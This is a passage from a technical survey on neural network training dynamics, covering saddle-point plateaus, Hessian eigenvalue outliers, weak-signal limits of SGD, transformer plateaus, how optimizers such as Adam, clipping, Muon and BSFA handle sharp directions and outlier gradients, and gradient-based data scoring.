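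Two other papers calculate the escape directions exactly. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), every direction of negative curvature at a symmetric saddle moves the two neurons apart. One of these directions has an eigenvalue twice as negative as the others, so a separation along it grows a hundredfold in the time the others grow tenfold. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) counts the Hessian eigenvalues on the plateau for a student with p neurons, a teacher with p\* neurons and N inputs. The Hessian has pp\* negative eigenvalues, all equal to −8/(pp\*), and each of their eigenvectors points one student neuron toward one teacher neuron. With N = 100, p = 4 and p\* = 2, it has 8 negative eigenvalues, 10 positive ones and 382 that are zero.

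Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, trained a network with two tanh neurons and four weights for two million steps on 100 examples of a function that a single neuron can represent, with and without noise in the labels. With noisy labels, the weights first slowed down near a region where the network reduces to a smaller one, which caused a plateau. They then drifted slowly near the ideal solution and finally left it for one that fit the noise.

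Maleknia and Sato report two positive Hessian eigenvalues on the plateau and usually one near the ideal solution, and they interpret these as unstable directions. Unstable directions correspond to negative eigenvalues of the loss Hessian, so they appear to have used the opposite sign in their count.

### Features learned one at a time

After escaping one saddle, a network can approach another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends Fukumizu and Amari's construction to convolutional and attention layers. It shows that a wide network can act as if it had fewer units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads), for example because two units have equal weights, and that gradient flow preserves this state. Training can therefore pass close to a saddle where the network acts as if it had one unit,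 then one where it acts as if it had two, and so on, with a plateau at each.

In linear networks, the data determine the length of the plateaus. Let sₖ be the k-th singular value of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs, which measures the strength of the k-th pattern linking them. If the weights start at a small size ε, those for the k-th pattern grow like e^(sₖt), so the network learns it after about ln(1/ε)/sₖ units of time. With ε = 0.001 and strengths of 1 and 0.5, the loss drops at times of about 6.9 and 13.8, with a plateau in between. With strengths of 1 and 0.9, the drops come at 6.9 and 7.7 and nearly merge.

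In networks whose output is quadratic in each unit's incoming weights, the starting values also matter. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A unit that starts at 0.0010 grows without bound as t approaches 1,000. At t = 1,000, a unit that started at 0.0009 has reached only 0.009.

Their simulations agreed with the theory. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in a simplified attention model, while widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the sₖ equal removed every plateau in the linear network except the first, but only shortened those in the attention model. Larger random starting weights generally shortened the plateaus.

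This account does not involve the sharpness, but it covers only part of what happens in practice. The analysis of the dynamics is partly heuristic and applies to two-layer networks, and the authors expect no such sequence in most networks with large random starting weights, or in tanh networks in general.

A network can also learn features while its loss is still flat. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves this for a network trained with exact, noise-free gradients to match a teacher. During the plateau, the network's features align with the input directions the teacher uses, and refitting the output would already improve predictions.

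### A signal too weak for SGD to follow

Minibatch training can plateau because the useful part of the gradient is much smaller than the noise. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) study targets that depend on only a few directions in a d-dimensional input x. In the simplest case there is one direction u, and the target is a function of z = u·x.

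The difficulty depends on the target's *information exponent*, k\*. For standard normal inputs, any such target is a sum of a constant and multiples of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. The exponent is the lowest degree among the polynomials in the sum. It is 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z, but only 1 for z³, which equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z.

A rough calculation gives the number of examples SGD needs with a single neuron and one example per step:

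1. In high dimensions, a random starting direction has a cosine of only about 1/√d with u.
2. At that alignment, the average push toward u is proportional to (1/√d)^(k\*−1), while the random push along u is of order 1.
3. After T steps, the average pushes add up to about T·d^(−(k\*−1)/2), and the random ones to about √T.
4. The signal therefore exceeds the noise only after about d^(k\*−1) steps.

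For k\* = 1, the signal is strong immediately, but SGD still needs about d examples because of the noise in the other directions. Barzilai and Shamir prove the corresponding lower bound for ordinary SGD and a broad class of networks, which is d^max(k\*−1, 1) examples up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, this is about a thousand examples for k\* = 2, a million for k\* = 3 and a billion for k\* = 4. Before SGD has seen that many examples, the weights move approximately like a random walk.

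The proof requires that rare, extreme gradients not dominate the updates, so it doesn't cover data in which a few outlier examples have far larger gradients than the rest.

Sparse parities are hard for a similar reason. The parity of three bits is uncorrelated with any one or two of them, so finding some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. Gaussian elimination learns parities efficiently, so the difficulty comes from the training method. For periodic functions, which extend parity to continuous inputs, Barzilai and Shamir prove that ordinary SGD on two-layer networks can't succeed with any number of examples polynomial in d. But they also cite earlier work in which SGD learned parities with a highly artificial network, so the difficulty also depends on the architecture.

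### An outlier that leads out of the plateau

Outlier eigenvalues can also end a plateau. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose first layer learns from n examples with d normally distributed inputs. The target depends on a few input directions, each classed as easy or hard. A direction is hard if knowing the target value and the inputs along the other relevant directions doesn't change the average input along it. For example, if the target is y = z², then z and −z produce the same y, so the direction of z is hard. If y depends symmetrically on two inputs z₁ and z₂, the direction of their sum is generally easy and the direction of their difference is hard.

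Gradient descent can learn the easy directions in a few steps. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights still have essentially no correlation with the hard ones when n and d are large. At that point the gradient is small, and the Hessian determines what happens next. For a single neuron with output σ(θ·x), the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ℓ″σ′² + ℓ′σ″

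The derivatives of ℓ are with respect to the output. The first term of gᵢ belongs to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and the second can be negative.

If y = z², the loss is ½(f − y)², the activation is σ(u) = ½u² and all the weights are zero, then σ′ = 0, σ″ = 1 and ℓ′ = −y, so gᵢ = −zᵢ². With unlimited data, the curvature is −3 (minus the average of z⁴) along the direction the network needs to learn and −1 along every perpendicular direction. The unlearned feature's direction is therefore an outlier, with an eigenvalue below the bulk.

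With limited data, chance correlations spread out the bulk. If the bulk spreads far enough to cover −3, no eigenvector stands out in the direction of the feature. Montanari and Wang calculate the threshold that n/d must exceed for the Hessian to develop an isolated negative eigenvalue below the bulk. Its eigenvector has a definite overlap with the hard directions.

This outlier behaves very differently from the ones that limit the learning rate:

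| | Sharp outlier | Escape outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | Positive, far above the bulk | Negative, below the bulk |
| Main source | Gauss-Newton part | Curvature of the network's outputs |
| Multiplier per step | 1 − ηλ, which is below −1 past the stability limit | 1 + η\|λ\|, always above 1 |
| Effect on training | Oscillation and a cap on the learning rate | Steady growth that ends the plateau |

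Montanari and Wang tested their thresholds on y = z² with a single neuron and up to 4,000 inputs, repeating each setting 60 times. They predicted thresholds of about 6.0 examples per input for the GeLU activation and 3.6 for an activation that is quadratic near zero. In both cases, the success rate jumped from near zero to near one around the predicted value. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per input, so gradient descent with GeLU needs about twelve times as much data.

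For GeLU, the calculated threshold was 4.35 at the start of training, 5.85 after ten steps and about 6.05 in the long run. Early training, which slightly overfits the data, therefore makes the feature harder to find in this example.

The theory also accounts for a form of *grokking*, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has lowered its training loss. In runs with 5,000 inputs, the neuron never learned the feature at 5 examples per input, but it learned it after about 300 steps at 10 examples per input and after about 100 steps at 15. Just above the threshold, the escape eigenvalue is barely separate from the bulk, so learning takes longer.

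The results about the Hessian are proved only for a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang hypothesize that the isolated eigenvalue is linked to later learning, and they support this with a heuristic argument and these simulations.

### Plateaus in transformers

Gopalani and Hu's transformer eventually learned to add neighboring numbers modulo 17, but during the plateau it had learned only part of the task. The first output was just a copy of the first input, and the network got it right while still failing on the other outputs. On multi-digit addition, it learned the leading carry digit first.

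The other outputs were repetitive, and the share of outputs equal to the next one rose to about 0.8 within roughly 50 steps. The network's internal representations of different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. This collapse occurred after the attention layer, not before it. When the correct answers were a single repeated number, the loss had no noticeable plateau, which suggests that repetition is easier to learn.

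Gopalani and Hu then intervened on the attention, the part of the model that had been improving during the plateau. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6 and made training converge faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the collapse and the plateau. When they fixed the attention at its final values and trained the later layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. Fixing the embeddings or the feedforward layer at their final values didn't remove it.

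These interventions show that slow learning of attention causes most of the plateau, but Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention learns slowly. The cause may be a saddle like the one in the two-weight example, because attention is useful only once later layers use what it selects, and those layers have little to use until attention improves.

Large language models show similar signs of collapse early in training. In four Pythia models, the average similarity of representations started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps, and the models often produced the same token repeatedly. In OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. These measurements show that the collapse happens in large models, but not what causes it or whether it slows their training.

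### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms predict different responses to a few simple interventions.

Lowering the learning rate in a valley shrinks the oscillation, so the loss should drop within a few steps if oscillation was keeping it up. At a saddle, a lower rate makes the escape take proportionally more steps. If the plateau comes from a weak signal, a lower rate shouldn't shorten it, because the ratio of signal to noise per example stays about the same.

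In a valley, enlarging the batch reduces the part of the loss due to noise. At a saddle, noise can supply the first push along the escape direction, but the plateau's length depends only logarithmically on the size of that push. If the weights must grow a thousandfold to escape, a push ten times smaller makes the plateau only a third longer. Noise can also delay escape. Maleknia and Sato cite a study of a similar two-neuron network in which a certain amount of noise synchronized the neurons and lengthened the plateau. Barzilai and Shamir expect that when the signal is weak, a larger batch will reduce the number of steps but not the number of examples.

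In a valley, removing the dominant component stops the oscillation without slowing progress along the floor, at least for a while. At a saddle, it should leave the escape direction untouched because that direction curves downward. When the signal is weak, it should change little because the noise is spread over all the input directions.

The lowest eigenvalue should be close to zero in a valley and negative at a saddle, unless the saddle is the flat kind found in deep networks. If the signal is weak, no isolated negative eigenvalue should be visible.

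| Test | Steep valley | Saddle | Weak signal | Run on a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | Quick drop in loss, then slower progress | Longer plateau | No improvement | Yes, Sahasrabudhe |
| Larger batch | Less noise in the loss | Small change, either way | Fewer steps, same number of examples | Yes, Sahasrabudhe |
| Remove dominant component | Less oscillation, same progress | Plateau remains | Plateau remains | Not in these studies |
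| Lowest eigenvalue | Near zero | Negative | Near zero or hidden in the bulk | Yes, Sahasrabudhe; Maleknia and Sato |

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) ran three of the tests on a transformer with about 600,000 weights. Each six-character string had K possible answers, and a two-character selector determined which one was correct. A network that ignores the selector can only guess among the K answers, which gives a loss of ln K, or about 3.0 for K = 20. The loss reached this level within a few hundred steps and stayed there, sometimes for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply.

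Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 steps to 7,550, whereas a saddle without noise would be escaped about seven times faster at the higher rate. At 0.005, the run never converged. Enlarging the batch from 32 to 512 cut the plateau from 23,200 steps to 1,000, but the number of examples processed during the plateau changed by at most a factor of 1.8, which is close to the prediction for a weak signal.

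The lowest eigenvalue was about −0.005, compared with a sharpness of about 2.8, and it became slightly positive after the network had learned the task. The plateau was therefore a saddle with a very shallow downhill direction. Successive movements of the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions until the loss began to drop, when they lined up. The evidence best fits a shallow saddle combined with noise strong enough to hide the downhill direction.

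Sahasrabudhe proposes that the noise is concentrated along the sharp directions, where it disturbs the weights without helping them escape. If so, outliers would prolong the plateau without causing it. But the study didn't measure the direction of the noise, and it used AdamW, whose stability limits differ from those of SGD. Most results also come from single runs. In a smaller version of the task, with three runs per setting, the average plateau lasted 2,850, 3,250 and 2,183 steps at learning rates of 0.005, 0.007 and 0.01, so it didn't lengthen steadily as the learning rate rose.

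Sahasrabudhe estimated the eigenvalues with 50 rounds of power iteration, the repeated multiplication described earlier. That may be too few to find the lowest eigenvalue accurately. The usual way to find it with this method is to subtract the Hessian from a multiple of the identity matrix, here about 2.8. Fifty rounds would then favor a direction with eigenvalue −0.005 over one with eigenvalue zero by only about 9%. The estimate can't fall below the true lowest eigenvalue, so the negative value on the plateau is trustworthy, though the true one may be more negative. The small positive value at the end is weaker evidence that the network had reached a minimum, because the true lowest eigenvalue could still be negative.

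The remaining test is to remove the dominant component. Nicolas and colleagues did this with a filter in ordinary image training, and it even slightly lowered the training loss at a given step. Applying the same filter to Sahasrabudhe's network in the middle of its plateau would directly test whether outliers prolong the plateau. If noise along the sharp directions delays the escape, the filter should shorten the plateau. If the plateau stays the same length, the shallow saddle alone would be the more likely cause.

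## How do optimizers handle outliers?

A plain SGD step is proportional to the gradient, so the sharpest directions and the most extreme examples determine most of its length. The optimizers people use in practice break this proportionality by capping the gradient, averaging it over time or rescaling it separately for each weight.

### What happens to a large gradient component

The two-weight valley from earlier has curvature 1000 along x and 1 along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), although nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along y. A good optimizer would shrink the x component and leave the y component unchanged.

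Global gradient clipping caps the gradient's length at a threshold τ by multiplying the gradient g by min(τ/‖g‖, 1). If g is (10, 0.5), where the first component is the outlier and the second is useful, then ‖g‖ is about 10.01. Setting τ = 1 gives a factor of about 0.1, so the update uses (0.999, 0.050). This shrinks both components about tenfold. Clipping each weight's gradient separately at 1 gives (1, 0.5), which leaves the useful component unchanged.

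Momentum steps along a running sum of gradients, m ← βm + g, usually with β = 0.9. In this sum, a gradient component that keeps its sign grows to 1/(1 − β) = 10 times its size. A component that flips sign at every step, as happens when the optimizer overshoots, settles at 1/(1 + β) ≈ 0.53 times its size. Dampening multiplies each new gradient by a constant below 1 before adding it to the sum, which with plain momentum is equivalent to lowering the learning rate.

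Sign descent ignores the gradient's size and moves every weight by η in the downhill direction. Adam is a smoothed version of this. For each weight it keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

The weight then moves by −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε). The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Kunstner, Chen and colleagues point out in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023), this update becomes exactly sign descent if m and v keep only the latest gradient and ε is zero.

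Suppose Adam has a learning rate of η = 0.001 and the first gradient for weights x and y is (10, 0.5). Then m̂ and √v̂ are both (10, 0.5), so each weight moves by 0.001. If x overshoots and the next gradient is (−10, 0.5), m becomes (−0.1, 0.095). Bias correction divides m by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, giving (−0.53, 0.5), while √v̂ stays at (10, 0.5). Now x moves back by only 0.000053, while y moves by 0.001 again.

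The table gives the step sizes along x and y, in multiples of the learning rate. The last column assumes that the x component has been flipping sign for a long time while the y component has stayed the same.

| Method | First step (x, y) | After many sign flips in x (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10, 0.5 | 10, 0.5 |
| Global clipping at 1 | 1.0, 0.05 | 1.0, 0.05 |
| Clipping each weight at 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
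| Momentum 0.9 | 10, 0.5 | 5.3, 5 |
| Momentum 0.9, dampening 0.9 | 1, 0.05 | 0.53, 0.5 |
| Sign descent | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Adam | 1, 1 | 0.05, 1 |

The per-weight methods do well here because the sharp direction lines up with a single weight. If the valley were rotated so that the sharp direction was (1, 1), the same gradient would be about (7.4, 6.7), and sign descent would step entirely in the sharp direction. In real networks, sharp directions line up only partly with particular weights. In several of the networks that Rosenfeld and Risteski examined, the top eigenvector lay mostly in the first layer, so smaller steps for that layer's weights would remove some of the oscillation.

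Muon, which Jordan and co-authors introduced in 2024, doesn't depend on this match within a layer. It treats the momentum of each weight matrix as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1. If the singular values are 10 and 0.5, Muon takes roughly equal steps along both singular directions, however they are oriented. A possible drawback is that Muon also enlarges weak directions that are mostly sampling noise, as most of the gradient directions in Thomas's experiments were. According to *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025), most current implementations of Muon still use AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, for normalization layers, text embeddings and output layers.

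### A single extreme gradient

An outlier example can also produce one huge gradient that doesn't recur. If a weight's gradient is normally 1 but is 100 on one batch, plain SGD moves the weight as far in that step as in 100 ordinary ones.

Under Adam, the outlier enters both averages. With the constants above, v rises from 1 to about 11, and the extra movement over the following steps adds up to about 30 ordinary steps. If 0.999 is replaced with 0.95 in v, as is common for language models, v rises to about 500 and the extra movement is only about 6 ordinary steps. But the larger v then shrinks the weight's normal steps. With 0.999, they are still less than half their usual size a thousand steps later, while with 0.95 they recover to half size after about a hundred.

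Global clipping limits an outlier gradient before it enters either of Adam's moving averages. But clipping has less effect on Adam than on SGD, because multiplying every gradient by the same factor leaves Adam's steps almost unchanged. Clipping changes Adam's steps noticeably only when it shrinks some batches' gradients more than others.

### Effective learning rates

Song and colleagues measured how fast different optimizers move in the dominant and bulk subspaces. If P projects onto the dominant subspace and Δ is the distance moved downhill, wₜ − wₜ₊₁, the dominant effective learning rate is

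η_dom = (Δ · P∇L) / ‖P∇L‖²

The bulk rate uses I − P in place of P. For plain gradient descent, both equal the learning rate. Song and colleagues averaged them over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training, using the small transformer from their earlier experiments. Gradient descent had a learning rate of 0.01 and Adam 0.001:

| Optimizer | Dominant rate (standard deviation) | Bulk rate (standard deviation) |
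|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 (0) | 0.0100 (0) |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 (0.0232) | 0.0828 (0.0576) |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 (0.0054) | 0.4672 (0.3555) |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 (0.0101) | 2.6639 (1.2480) |

The momentum row is close to the simple example's prediction of a rate of 0.1 for a steady component and about 0.005 for a flipping one. In Adam with momentum, the dominant steps vary widely around zero, so the dominant rate averages almost zero, with a standard deviation 25 times the mean. The ratio of nearly 7,000 between the bulk and dominant rates is therefore not meaningful. Adam without momentum gives a steadier comparison, with a bulk rate about 14 times the dominant one.

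The training loss fell faster in the runs with higher bulk rates, and Song and colleagues found the same in other networks. This supports their view that momentum and Adam work partly by amplifying movement in the bulk. But a correlation among four optimizers doesn't rule out other reasons for Adam's speed. Adam's effective rates also rise as gradients shrink. A weight that moves 0.001 per step has an effective rate of 1 if its gradient is 0.001 and 10 if its gradient is 0.0001.

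### Why does Adam beat SGD on transformers?

SGD with momentum trains many image networks as well as Adam does, but it has usually done much worse on language models. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each involving a different kind of outlier.

*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy et al., 2019) measured how far minibatch gradients were from the full gradient. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, the distances clustered around their mean. For BERT, a language model, the distances were heavy-tailed, with a few batches much further away than the rest, and the estimated variance had not settled even after nearly ten million samples.

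Outliers can be modeled as gradient noise whose variance may be infinite, but whose size raised to some power α between 1 and 2 has a finite average. If the variance is infinite, SGD with a fixed learning rate fails even on the parabola ½x², because the expected squared gradient is infinite after every step. Clipping restores convergence by shrinking the largest gradients, but it also introduces bias, so the threshold has to balance bias against variance. With the best settings, the gradient's size after k steps falls as k^(−(α − 1)/(3α − 2)), and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Halving the gradient takes 16 times as many steps when α = 2 (finite variance) and 32 times as many when α = 1.5.

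*Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* reports that global clipping sped up SGD but left it far behind Adam. Clipping each weight's gradient separately, with a threshold that followed the size of recent gradients, did better than Adam, reaching a validation loss of 1.615 on a 12-layer BERT against Adam's 1.718. The heavy tails in the gradient noise came from both the data and the architecture. An attention model had them even with random Gaussian inputs, while a version without attention had them only with Wikipedia text.

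Kunstner, Chen and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and SGD persisted or grew as batch size increased, which suggests that minibatch noise does not cause it. They trained small language models with batches of up to nearly the whole dataset, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. As the noise fell, Adam made more progress per step, while SGD hardly improved beyond a certain batch size.

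With small batches, sign descent, a simpler algorithm than Adam, was sometimes worse than SGD, but with momentum and the full batch it closed most of the gap to Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less. The full-batch improvement therefore comes mainly from the direction of the step, which sign descent changes and rescaling doesn't. Heavy-tailed noise could still matter at small batch sizes.

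In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of Adam's advantage in token frequencies. Under Zipf's law, a common rule of thumb, the k-th most frequent token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With 50,000 tokens, the most common one then makes up about 9% of the text, and the 49,000 outside the top thousand together make up about a third. Slow learning of rare tokens can therefore keep the average loss high.

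Their simplest model gives each token k its own weight wₖ and the loss ½πₖwₖ², where πₖ is the token's frequency. The curvature along wₖ is then πₖ, and gradient descent gives

wₖ ← (1 − ηπₖ)wₖ

The common tokens are the outlier directions here, and they limit the learning rate. If the most common token has a frequency of 0.1, a learning rate of 10 removes its error in one step. At that learning rate, each step removes only 0.1% of the error for a token with a frequency of 0.0001, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 4,600 steps. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed because its steps don't depend on the token frequency πₖ.

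When GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia text, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam improved on all frequency groups. A modified MNIST dataset reproduced this imbalance in images. Half of it consisted of the usual ten digits, and the other half of about 10,000 new classes with five examples each, made by adding a barcode to existing digits. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance.

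Class imbalance alone isn't enough to slow gradient descent. They also constructed imbalanced datasets with nearly perpendicular inputs, and gradient descent learned every class quickly. They don't claim that imbalance is the only cause of the gap.

Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest a way to reconcile the first two results. In their view, the large gradients that cause problems for SGD come from opposing signals. Larger batches may not average these gradients away, because the gradient can be heavy-tailed across weights even without sampling noise.

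For example, in the earlier one-weight model of images with sky, if the weight has overshot to 0.05, the full-batch gradient pushes it back with a strength of about 0.25. The minibatch noise also has a standard deviation of about 0.25 with 128 images, but only about 0.06 with 2,048. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't change the push, so the weight can still overshoot.

Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked its weights along the top Hessian eigenvector. Gradient descent and SGD bounced between the walls of a valley in the loss landscape, and momentum softened the bounces. Adam moved smoothly along one side of the valley, and its steps across the valley became tiny as it neared the floor. In a ResNet-18 trained with full-batch Adam, the network's internal response to colored squares also shrank quickly, and the oscillation soon ended.

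SplitSGD, the SGD variant from the earlier ResNet-56 experiment, has only the features its designers thought important. It uses momentum and dampening of 0.9, and takes fixed-size steps for weights whose averaged gradient is above a threshold and ordinary steps for the rest.

SplitSGD matched Adam on ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, while plain SGD was very sensitive to its settings and did worse even at the best ones tested. Only about 10% to 25% of the weights were above the threshold at each step according to the main text, though the appendix implies 20% to 30%. On GPT-2, about half the weights were above it at first, and that share gradually fell. SplitSGD's loss curve followed Adam's closely, including its oscillations, but the comparison covered only early training.

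The GPT-2 result is mostly about sign descent. SplitSGD used the same learning rate for both kinds of step and switched between them at a gradient size of about one millionth, so a weight with a gradient just below that threshold moved about a million times less than one with a gradient just above it. SplitSGD was therefore close to sign descent on the weights above the threshold and barely moved the rest.

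The role of dampening is less clear. In an experiment on ResNet-110, the fixed steps mattered most early in training and dampening helped later. But after the first few steps, turning dampening off has the same effect as lowering the threshold tenfold and raising the ordinary learning rate tenfold, so the apparent benefit of dampening may have come from the threshold. Rosenfeld and Risteski didn't test whether the gap between SGD and Adam disappears without opposing signals.

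### Where the dispute stands

Recent work suggests that batch size is the main factor missing from earlier explanations. Srećković and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on a fixed total of 1.3 billion tokens. SGD with momentum came close to Adam at a batch size of 64 but fell behind at 256 and 1,024. SGD did better than Adam with 410 million weights and a batch size of 8, and with a billion weights and a batch size of 16.

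The gap between SGD and Adam is smaller at small batch sizes, which is the opposite of what the heavy-tailed noise account predicts, since small batches are noisier. The pattern is consistent with a limit on how much progress SGD can make per step. With sequences of 512 tokens, the budget allows about 40,000 steps at a batch size of 64 but only about 2,500 at 1,024. If curvature limits SGD's learning rate, a cleaner gradient can't make up for the lost steps. When Srećković and colleagues gave SGD more steps at large batch sizes, the gap narrowed. But small batches use modern hardware poorly, so Adam keeps its practical advantage.

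Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested the main explanations across text, images, genomes and graphs, tuning learning rate and momentum for every batch size. None explained the gap everywhere:

- **Token imbalance.** Adam kept its advantage on human DNA with a vocabulary of only five nearly equally common tokens. SGD could win on ImageNet-21K, whose roughly 19,000 classes follow a Zipf distribution.
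- **Attention.** In a language model that used convolutions instead of attention, SGD's final loss was about 10% higher than Adam's. With attention it was about 8% higher.
- **Smaller design choices.** Replacing the ReLU activation with the smoother GeLU shifted the advantage toward Adam.

As the batch size grew, the advantage commonly moved from SGD to Adam. The batch size at this crossover varied with the data and the architecture, and was much larger for images. The accompanying theoretical model compares a sign-based method with SGD that takes steps of normalized length. Depending on the curvature and the amount of noise, it predicts either a crossover or one method doing better at every batch size. This is consistent with sharp directions and noise both contributing to the difference between the optimizers, with neither fully explaining it.

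The comparison depends on how well each method is tuned. The main experiments used the same averaging constant for both of Adam's running averages, and tuning the two constants separately improved Adam's results at batch sizes near 1. The gap also shrank when a network was large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly, but it persisted when training used each token at most once, as is usual for large language models.

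Another recent explanation is that SGD cannot sustain large effective learning rates. According to *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025), some researchers attribute much of the gap to this. Sharp directions cause the same difficulty on a bowl-shaped loss.

### Scaling the two subspaces separately

Adam shrinks steps along sharp directions only indirectly. The method in *BSFA* does so explicitly, by rescaling the dominant and bulk parts of each update by separate factors, α and γ. The earlier image experiments used Lanczos iteration to find the sharp directions, which takes 10.28 seconds per estimate even on a tiny transformer.

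The practical version finds the sharp directions from the oscillation along them. It stores the most recent updates, 60 in the larger experiments, and computes the directions in which they vary most, which takes 0.12 seconds on the same transformer. *BSFA* proves that this recovers the sharp directions on a quadratic loss if the oscillations along them decay more slowly than the movement along the flat directions. For example, if ηλ is 1.99 along the sharp direction and 0.02 along the flat one, each step multiplies the two components by −0.99 and 0.98, so the sharp one eventually dominates. The proof therefore suits training near the edge of stability.

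To save memory, the method treats each block of weights separately and leaves out the embedding and output layers. On language models with 72 million and 134 million weights, and on a vision transformer, it reached AdamW's results in about half the steps. Each step took 9% to 18% longer. For the smaller language model, the comparison was:

| Optimizer | Examples per processor at a time | Memory per processor | Steps | Total time | Validation loss |
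|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 30 | 10.2 GB | 100,000 | 10.7 hours | 2.54 |
| AdamW | 60 | 17.6 GB | 100,000 | 9.3 hours | 2.54 |
| BSFA | 30 | 18.2 GB | 50,000 | 5.9 hours | 2.49 |

BSFA was about 1.6 times as fast while using a similar amount of memory. Storing its history in 4-bit numbers cut memory use to 11.5 GB and raised the loss slightly, to 2.54.

Training diverged when Zhou and colleagues applied the method to attention and feedforward layers but not to normalization layers. Applying it only to normalization layers prevented large loss spikes but didn't speed up training. They avoided values of α near zero, which would suppress useful movement if the sharp directions were estimated inaccurately. They had to tune α and γ for each task, and they tested no model with more than 134 million weights.

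Zakarin and Singh tested a similar split on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a separate step size for each subspace. Larger steps in the bulk subspace gave a lower training loss, but some combinations of step sizes diverged, probably because of the same rise in sharpness that destabilized Bulk-SGD in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*. Suppressing movement in the dominant subspace too strongly can therefore make training unstable.

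### Preventing loss spikes in large runs

Large training runs rely on simpler measures. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues used a typical recipe for both Adam and SGD. They clipped the global gradient norm at 1, raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of steps and then lowered it to zero. Their language models also normalize signals at several points inside the network.

Clipping limits the damage from an occasional bad batch, and it can also prevent divergence when the learning rate is too high. On the earlier parabola with curvature 20, gradient descent with η = 0.11 diverges because each step multiplies the error by −1.2. Clipping the gradient at 1 limits each step to 0.11, so the weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum, about 0.055 away on each side, and the loss stays near 0.03.

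Clipping probably helps large-batch SGD by containing persistent overshooting. Srećković and colleagues found that clipping took effect more often at large batch sizes, where gradients are less noisy. Without clipping, training diverged at large batch sizes but did just as well at small ones. If the problem were rare noisy batches, clipping would have taken effect more often and mattered more at small batch sizes.

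Some teams also skip batches automatically, canceling the update when the loss or gradient norm is far above its recent average. Unlike clipping, this keeps the batch out of Adam's running averages. The threshold needs to be high, since a batch containing something the model has yet to learn can also have a large gradient.

Teams can also skip batches after the loss spikes. While Google was training the largest version of its language model PaLM, described in a 2022 report, the loss spiked roughly 20 times despite clipping. The team restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches around it, and the spike didn't return. The same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so they were harmful only in combination with the weights the model had at the time.

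## Does removing or taming outliers change the finished model?

Clipping gradients and skipping batches can keep a run stable, but a stable run doesn't necessarily produce a model with higher test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on new data. Researchers have looked for an effect on test accuracy by removing extreme examples from the training data and by comparing runs in which the weights oscillate more or less along the sharp directions.

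### Scoring examples by gradient size

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, ranked training examples by the length of their gradients. Their GraNd score averages this length over several training runs with different random starting weights:

GraNd(x, y) = E‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" proves that leaving one example out of a small training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a tiny gradient therefore can't matter much at that moment. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because large gradients can cancel, as they do in opposing signals.

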